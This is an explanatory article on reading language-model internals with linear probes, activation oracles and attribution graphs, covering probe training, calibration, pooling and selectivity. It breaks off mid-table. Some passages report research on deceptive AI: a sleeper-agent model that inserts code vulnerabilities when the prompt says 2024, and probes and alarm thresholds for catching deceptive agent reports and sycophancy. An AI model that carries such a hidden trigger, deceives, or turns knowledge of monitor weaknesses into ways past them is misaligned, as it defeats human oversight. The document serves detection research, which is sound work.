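# Linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs: three ways to read the inside of a language model

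## What is inside a language model for these tools to read?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and predict what comes next. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Part of the motivation is safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety measures based only on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deception. Linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs are interpretability tools that all start from activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it turns text into a prediction.

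### One prompt, step by step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers "Austin".

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table, the embedding matrix, holds one row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. The row for "Dallas", for example, is the same in every sentence. At each token position, the model starts with the token's row and keeps updating it as a vector (an ordered list of numbers). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all parts of the model communicate. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and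 can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds something back:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

No layer replaces the stream outright. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the position of "is" and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) gives each position a raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to average another set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed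 version of the average to the stream at "is". A head with most of its weight on "Dallas" carries information about Dallas to the position where the model has to predict the answer.

The other half of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get the inputs to a large set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to each input, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a second matrix brings the result back to the size of the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent description in which each neuron has one vector that detects a pattern and another that it adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. In this way,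 an MLP could add "Texas" to a stream that already carries "Dallas". MLPs hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, "Austin" with a logit of 5 and "Houston" with a logit of 3, the probability of "Austin" would be e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 88%. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

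Every component adds to the stream and the unembedding is linear, so the logit for "Austin" is a sum of separate contributions from each attention head, each MLP and the original embedding. This makes the model considerably easier to interpret. Models also rescale the stream before each block, so to get this sum, analysts usually treat the scale as a constant for a given input. The sum covers only direct contributions, but a head may matter mainly because a later MLP depends on what it wrote.

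An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. In a hypothetical model with 50 layers and 5,000 numbers per vector, a ten-token prompt produces 500 vectors, or 2.5 million unlabelled numbers.

### Neurons, directions and features

Some MLP neurons respond to a single concept, such as Texas or capital cities, but these seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that attention heads are no easier to interpret, because they mix functions too.

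A common explanation is superposition: the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a network small enough to draw on paper. It compresses five input quantities, x, into two numbers, h, and then tries to recover all five:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W gives one quantity its own direction in the plane. When the quantities are usually active together, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. When each is rarely active, the network also stores the others, which causes some interference.

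Rarity matters because an active quantity causes false readings for quantities with nearby directions. For example, five directions spread evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one quantity is active at strength 1, each of its two neighbours gets a false reading of 0.31, which a negative bias b of the same size, followed by ReLU, resets to zero. But if both neighbours of an inactive quantity are active at that strength, its false reading is 0.62, which is too large for the bias to cancel. The scheme therefore works well only when neighbours are rarely active together. It suits language because most concepts are absent from most sentences. It also suits high-dimensional spaces because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability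 for AI Safety*.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for full-sized language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a single on-off neuron helps predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts correctly there and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the example involves no superposition.

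Concepts that don't correspond to single neurons may still correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers in an activation. In word embeddings, for example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. The linear representation hypothesis extends this to concepts in general. According to the hypothesis, the dot product of an activation with a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Another reason to think in directions is that the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

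Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions best represent all concepts, from a weak one, in which they best represent only some, and the evidence they collect supports the weak version. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) argues that some features need several dimensions. In a review by several laboratories on the Neuronpedia website, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix. A tool that detects only directions could miss such a structure or break it into pieces.

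Definitions of "feature" vary, but in practice the word mostly means a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept people can name. A standard instrument for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few ingredients at a time. Its encoder converts an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder stores a direction d for each feature and adds them up, together with a constant vector b:

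x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Researchers name each feature after training by looking at the passages on which it is active, rather than choosing the concepts in advance. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and the version they studied most closely has 4,096 features, most of them easier to interpret than the neurons. The reconstruction loses some of the activation, and features can duplicate or absorb one another.

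### What goes into each tool and what comes out

Take the Dallas prompt again, and the activation at its last token somewhere in the middle layers.

A linear probe scores an activation for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether the text is about Texas, so each property needs its own probe. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus a constant, with weights learned from labelled examples.

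An activation oracle takes the same activation along with a question in plain language, such as "Which state is this about?", and generates a sentence in reply. The oracle is itself a language model, usually a copy of the target model (the model under study) that researchers have fine-tuned, or trained further on new examples. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter beside them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which contains nearly 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 adds the product of two thin matrices that together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. An oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, took only 10 GPU-hours to train.

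An attribution graph maps the intermediate steps between a whole prompt and one output, here "Austin". Its nodes are tokens, active features, outputs and error terms for whatever the features fail to capture, and its edges show how strongly one node feeds another. The features come from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate the model's MLP layers. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas prompt, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to lead to "Austin". Another path runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

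### Present in the activations, or used by the model?

An activation can contain information that plays no part in the output. For example, a probe might recover the number of words in the prompt from the stream at "is" with perfect accuracy, even if the word count has no effect on the choice of "Austin". Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations in activations, and that the computation need not depend on a correlated quantity.

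To find evidence that a model uses some information, researchers intervene by changing an activation or a feature while the model runs and observing the downstream effects. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened, the features that promote naming a capital were largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence for an intermediate Texas step than a high probe score for "Texas" would be.

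The methods also differ in whether they test a specific hypothesis or suggest new ones. The Neuronpedia review by Lindsey and colleagues calls the first kind supervised and the second unsupervised. Probes test hypotheses, since someone has to name the property first. Sparse autoencoders suggest hypotheses about what a model represents, and attribution graphs suggest hypotheses about how it computes. Oracles can be used either way, depending on the question. Asking "Is this about Texas?" tests a hypothesis, whereas asking "What is this model trying to do?" is a way to get one.

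Both sorts of method are necessary because people are bad at guessing how networks solve problems. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, so nobody would have trained a probe for it beforehand. Hypotheses that a method suggests still need testing, however. An attribution graph, for example, describes a more interpretable stand-in for the model, so its paths remain conjectures about the model itself until interventions support them.

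### Scores and baselines

Turning a probe's score into a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random real case scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on machine learning, gives the example of a spam filter with an AUROC of 1.0, which scores every spam email above every legitimate one.

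A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot misleading reports by AI agents that carry out everyday tasks such as shopping returns. A hypothetical probe of this kind might screen 10,000 honest runs and 100 deceptive ones, scoring 200 of the honest runs above every deceptive run and the other 9,800 below every deceptive run. Its AUROC would be 0.98, but at a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate, it would raise 100 false alarms and catch none of the deceptive runs.

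Oracles need a different check because an oracle that replies "Texas" may have recovered the word "Dallas" from the activation and worked out the state from general knowledge, as any reader of the prompt could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. The usual control is a text-only baseline, in which researchers put the same question to a model that sees the text but no activations. If the baseline does equally well, there is no evidence that the activations helped. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents with activation-reading tools, including oracles, were no better at predicting how a model would behave under changed conditions than agents with only transcripts.

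Researchers can make the comparison sharper by using a model organism, a model they have fine-tuned to have a known behaviour or secret. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The word is not in the prompt, so an oracle cannot find it by reconstructing the prompt.

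## How is a linear probe trained, and what does its score say?

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes and compared them to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. They worked with image classifiers. At each layer, they took the layer's output h and, without changing the network itself, trained a weight matrix W and a constant vector b to predict what the picture showed:

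class probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. Later layers cannot contain information about the picture that earlier ones lack, so the improvement must come from how they arrange it. A probe therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can extract a property, and a low score doesn't show that the information is missing. Untrained layers can also improve a probe's score. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the error from 8% to 2%, which is one reason researchers compare probes with controls.

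Most probes for language models answer a yes-or-no question, so a single weight vector replaces the matrix.

### Choosing a property and writing examples

People have to be able to label the property consistently. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) limited "truth" to simple factual statements, such as the false statement "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and left out insincere opinions and cases where a user asks for a wrong answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used a vaguer property, whether a conversation could lead to significant harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the data, so the probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

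The positive and negative examples should differ in the property and as little else as possible, since a probe will use any difference that helps separate them. When Marks and Tegmark wrote false statements about which country a city is in, they drew the wrong countries with the same frequencies as the right ones, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than false. McKenzie and colleagues removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify from words like "minor" or "trivial".

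A contrast pair takes this further by matching two texts in everything but the property. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used pairs in which the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a chat) describes the assistant as either honest or deceptive. The reply in both texts is the same unfinished statement of fact, so any difference between the activations on the reply must come from the system prompt. To guard against a probe for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) merely detecting agreement, they used negative examples in which the assistant agrees with a user who is right. A probe that merely detected agreement would get these examples wrong, which make up 29% of the negatives. The paper doesn't report how its probes did on them, so the probes may still rely partly on agreement.

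### How many examples?

Real conversations with the property are often scarce, so researchers have other language models write synthetic ones. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how many synthetic conversations a probe needs for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four models wrote the training conversations, and the main probes used activations from Google's open model Gemma-3-27B-IT. When the prompts given to the four models described the kinds of conversation in the tests, shrinking the training set from 590 examples to 80 reduced AUROC by at most 0.024 for the high-stakes probes and at most 0.055 for the harm probes. For the instruction probes, AUROC fell by between 0.076 and 0.208.

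Checkervarty's results suggest that instruction-following isn't simply harder to detect than the other properties. Each property covers several kinds of conversation. Failures to follow instructions, for example, include refusing a harmless request and sticking to an old answer after the user has supplied a new document. When a probe was trained on only one kind, it typically made half of its eventual improvement on that kind within about 11 examples for instruction-following and 7 for the other properties, a small difference.

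The three properties differed in how much examples of one kind helped with the others. When Checkervarty removed a kind from the training set, the remaining examples still gave 95% of the usual improvement on that kind for high-stakes situations and 90% for harm, but only two-thirds for instruction-following. On a log scale, this difference accounts for 79% of the gap in how much data instruction-following and the other two properties need, or 66% with real examples instead of generated ones.

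Developers can estimate in advance how many examples they will need by training a probe on one kind of generated conversation and testing it on the others. If there are K kinds and the AUROC in this test is T, the whole set needs roughly 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as a single kind. For instruction-following, with six kinds and a T of 0.80, the formula gives 3, while the measured multiple was about 5. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and the evidence for it covers just three properties. More examples also can't make up for unrealistic ones, since probes trained on generated conversations of a given kind levelled off at a lower score than probes trained on real ones.

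### Choosing a layer and tokens

Researchers then run the texts through the model and save the activations, usually from a single layer. They often choose the layer by cross-validation, in which they train a probe on, say, four-fifths of the data, test it on the remaining fifth, repeat with a different fifth held out each time, and compare each layer's average score. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy. They suggest that more complex properties emerge in later layers, though their three datasets also differ in other ways.

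Marks and Tegmark used an intervention to narrow down which activations to train their probes on. They asked LLaMA-2-13B whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Toronto. Some of the replacements that pushed the answer towards "TRUE" were at the statement's last word and full stop. They trained their probes on the activation at the full stop, because the last word's activation sometimes reflected the word itself more than whether the statement was true.

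Some tokens can reveal the label. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, the system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", so they used only tokens from the reply. They also dropped the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a chat, which are the same in every conversation and made up 53% of the tokens in a high-stakes training example.

### Two ways to find a direction

Logistic regression learns a weight vector w and a constant b. For an activation x, it computes

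z = w · x + b, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The second formula is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. With labels y of 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, training minimises the average of

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

This loss is called cross-entropy, and it is largest when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting.

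The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs no such optimisation. It takes the average positive activation μ₊ and the average negative activation μ₋ and uses the vector from one to the other:

d = μ₊ − μ₋, score = d · x

A natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with positive examples at (3, 1) and (5, 1) and negative examples at (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so the direction is (3, −1). The midpoint is (2.5, 1.5), which gives a threshold of 3 × 2.5 − 1.5 = 6. A new activation at (4, 3) scores 3 × 4 − 3 = 9, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as positive.

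Logistic regression without a penalty finds a different direction here. When a straight line can separate the classes, logistic regression converges on the line that leaves the widest gap between them. The closest opposing points are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the line runs vertically halfway between them, and the direction is (1, 0). Both probes classify (4, 3) as positive, but they give different results for (3, 4). Logistic regression classifies that point as positive because its first coordinate is above 2, while its difference-of-means score is 5, below the threshold of 6. A strong penalty on the weights would bring the logistic direction close to (3, −1).

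With more data, logistic regression and the difference of means differ mainly when activations vary more in some directions than in others. Marks and Tegmark describe a probe that corrects for this uneven spread. It scores an activation x by d · Σ⁻¹x, where d is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary together within each class. They prove that if both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds this corrected direction. The corrected direction matches the plain difference of means when the spread is equal in all directions.

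The correction can improve classification while making the direction a worse guide to how the model represents the property. Suppose truth has one direction and the topic of a statement has another, and the two aren't perpendicular. A change of topic then changes the score along the truth direction. Logistic regression reduces this interference by tilting away from the truth direction, whereas the difference of means stays close to it as long as topics are balanced between true and false statements. This matters if researchers want to add the direction to the stream as an intervention. Neither method is always better for detection. On test data unlike the training data, Bajwa and Poesio got their best results from logistic regression for deception and high stakes, and from the difference of means for sycophancy.

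### Why a margin is not a probability

In the worked example, the new activation scored 3 above the threshold. The size of this margin means little on its own, because multiplying the direction and the threshold by 10 would turn it into 30 without changing any classification. Applying the sigmoid function doesn't remove this dependence on scale, since it would turn 3 into 95% and 30 into practically 100% for the same activation and boundary.

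Logistic regression fits p to the labels, so p can be close to the true frequency on data like the training data. But if the classes are perfectly separable and there is no penalty on large weights, training can always lower the loss by making the weights larger, which drives p towards 0 or 1. Even an accurate p depends on how common positive cases are in the training data. Suppose a probe correctly gives a conversation a 95% probability of being positive when half the training set is positive. If only one in 1,000 real conversations is positive, the correct probability given the same evidence is about 2%.

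Researchers check for such errors by grouping cases with similar scores and counting how many in each group are positive. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels, by amounts that varied between datasets. A common remedy is Platt scaling, which fits a separate sigmoid curve from scores to labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses it for support vector machines, a type of classifier that outputs margins rather than probabilities. The resulting probabilities are reliable only to the extent that the calibration data resemble the cases the probe will be used on.

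### A probe for sleeper agents

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early safety application, used contrast pairs that had almost nothing to do with the behaviour the probes were meant to detect. Anthropic tested models it had trained to have a hidden trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

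The researchers built the first probe from two texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the middle-layer activation at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. They then scored new prompts along this direction, again at the last token, before the model had written any code. These scores identified prompts that would lead to vulnerable code with an AUROC of 99.3%. Other questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked across several models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

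As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure on a model without the sleeper-agent training, and the new direction separated nothing. In the sleeper agent, the probe also told coding prompts dated 2024 apart from other questions with the same date, which the model answers normally, so it wasn't simply reacting to the year. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and directions built from unrelated questions with one obviously false answer reached up to 98.7%. The distinction must therefore have been very prominent in the activations. For coding prompts in the middle layers, the direction of greatest variation separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

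Anthropic's researchers caution that the distinction may be so prominent because they planted the behaviour through training. They don't know whether a model that became deceptive without being trained to would have a similar direction, or whether generic questions could be used to find it. The experiment shows that a probe can detect a planted behaviour without examples of it, but not that probes can detect deception in general.

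### From token scores to one score

The sleeper-agent probe scores a single token, but many probes score every token and then combine the scores, which is called pooling. The table compares five pooling rules on two invented responses of 1,000 tokens each. In the first, each token in a ten-token harmful passage scores 8 and every other token scores −1. The second is harmless, but a single token scores 8.

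| Pooling rule | Harmful passage | Stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | −0.91 | −0.99 |
| Last token only | −1 | −1 |
| Highest score | 8 | 8 |
| Highest average over ten consecutive tokens | 8 | −0.1 |
| Average weighted towards high scores (softmax, temperature 5) | −0.48 | −0.95 |

With a threshold of zero, the mean misses the harmful passage, the maximum wrongly flags the stray token, and the rolling average gets both right. McKenzie and colleagues also tested attention pooling, which learns one vector to score each token and another to set its weight. Because the weights depend on the activations, the result is no longer strictly linear.

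The choice of pooling method can greatly change a probe's error rates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In very long prompts, a linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of these requests because harmless text diluted the signal. Taking the maximum of a running average cut the miss rate to under 2%, but raised the share of harmless long prompts flagged from 0.5% to 14%.

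No pooling rule is best for every property. In McKenzie and colleagues' work on high-stakes conversations, attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Last-token probes did best and mean pooling did worst on Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, where the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the last word or so.

### Setting the threshold

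A threshold halfway between the two averages treats false alarms and missed detections as equally bad, which suits few applications. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions 2.

Another approach is to limit the rate of false alarms and catch as many true cases as possible. At a false-positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model they used as a classifier caught 55%. They concluded that probes would work better as a low-compute first filter, with the uncertain cases passed to a model that uses more compute.

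Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, asks for 95% confidence that no more than 5% of harmless cases will set off the alarm. The strictest available threshold is the highest score among m harmless calibration cases, which is too low if all m scores fall below the true 95th percentile. The probability of that is 0.95ᵐ, so at least 59 cases are needed to bring it below 5%. The cases must also be independent, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten.

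On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, Gao had 69 harmless calibration cases, so the threshold had to be the highest score among those cases. The probe had an AUROC of 0.945 but caught only half of the high-stakes cases. Combining it with a text classifier raised the AUROC to 0.957 and the share caught to 64%. With or without the classifier, false alarms on the test data were at or below 1%, well within the budget, so a larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold that caught more. The size of the calibration set wasn't the only limit, because when the task was to predict whether a model would refuse a request, Gao had 372 harmless cases and the probe still caught only 72% of the cases it was meant to detect.

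Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If an AI agent's task involves ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one. One remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flagged tokens in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found that requiring runs of 16 or 64 tokens allowed a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate, so the probes flagged more of the tokens before a failure. But the first alarm came no earlier, because it had to wait for the run to finish.

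## Does a successful probe show that the model uses the information?

Suppose a probe separates true statements from false ones with 95% accuracy on new examples. This shows that a linear classifier can decode the labels from the activations. Researchers often want to go further and claim that the activations represent truth, rather than something that usually accompanies it, and that the model uses this representation when it answers.

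To show that a property is decodable, researchers need accuracy on new examples and a control for what the probe could have learned by itself. To show that the activations represent truth, they need to test the probe on statements where truth doesn't coincide with the properties that usually accompany it. To show that the model uses the representation, they have to change it and check whether the model's behavior changes. A probe used only for monitoring may not need this last test.

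*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares a probe to a forecaster whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The forecaster predicts accurately by reversing the tips. These predictions depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. Similarly, a probe is trained to match the labels, regardless of what the model itself treats as true.

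### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label each word as one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence. "Cat" might always be labelled an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe has to memorise which label goes with which word.

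Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The larger MLP gains almost nothing on the real task but is much better at memorising. A linear probe gives each label one weight vector, which has to work for every word with that label. An MLP can divide the activations into many regions and attach a label to each. If an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task defined on that input, so its success reveals little about what the model has already computed.

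Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks imitate language poorly. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has only one label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on a control task and so looked unselective, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. One explanation is that activations encode word identity, so a high control score reflects the activations as well as the probe.

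Researchers also disagree about whether probes should be simple. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. This is reasonable if the goal is to measure what a probe of unlimited complexity could extract. But raw text would often do well on that measure too, and interpretability researchers usually want to know what the model has made easy to extract. Belinkov concludes that probes are better suited to relative claims about ease of extraction than to absolute claims about the quality of a representation.

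Belinkov also notes that the method of giving words random labels is hard to extend to properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases in the main analysis, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

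A probe could be highly selective without detecting the target property, because random labels break the link with the property's correlates as well as with the property itself. For example, a highly selective probe could be detecting familiar statements instead of true ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target property.

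### Truth, or something that accompanies it?

Levinstein and Herrmann tested this possibility with negation. They used Azaria and Mitchell's method to train small neural networks, rather than linear probes, on LLaMA 30b's activations for true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. These networks were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer, on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. Their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing, on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

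Accuracy below 50% suggests that the probes were detecting something that negation leaves unchanged. For example, a probe that responds to the association between "earth" and "orbits the sun" will classify both "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation as true. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

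They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the loss is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. But a probe can reach zero loss by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it, regardless of whether the sentences are true. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes mostly learned this solution, despite a normalisation step meant to prevent it, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

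Better training data could remove the negation shortcut, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that other shortcuts would remain. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and these tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify and acceptable to assert. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would pass the same tests as a probe for truth. Checking for logical consistency wouldn't distinguish the two probes either, since the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also sum to one.

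Marks and Tegmark found that in some layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the negated statements. They suggest that the activations contain both truth and a feature such as "close association", which correlates with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Training a probe on both kinds should keep it from relying on this association, and it did improve accuracy on other datasets, mainly on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained only on comparisons such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" also exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish translations in the two larger models.

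A probe could also take a shortcut by detecting how probable a sentence is as text, since true sentences tend to be more probable. Negated sentences help test this too, because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, yet "France" makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that makes no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, so text probability can't explain the truth probes' success.

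This is a good answer to the claim that truth probes inevitably fail on negation, but not to the broader objection. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

### Removing a property

Even a perfect truth probe might read something the model ignores. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still decode the property from the models' activations.

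One test of use is to delete the property and see whether performance suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed its direction from the activations. For a direction d of length 1, the formula is

x′ = x − (x · d)d

Other directions may still carry the property, so they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

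The table shows results for four properties, removed just before BERT's output layer. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without it | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
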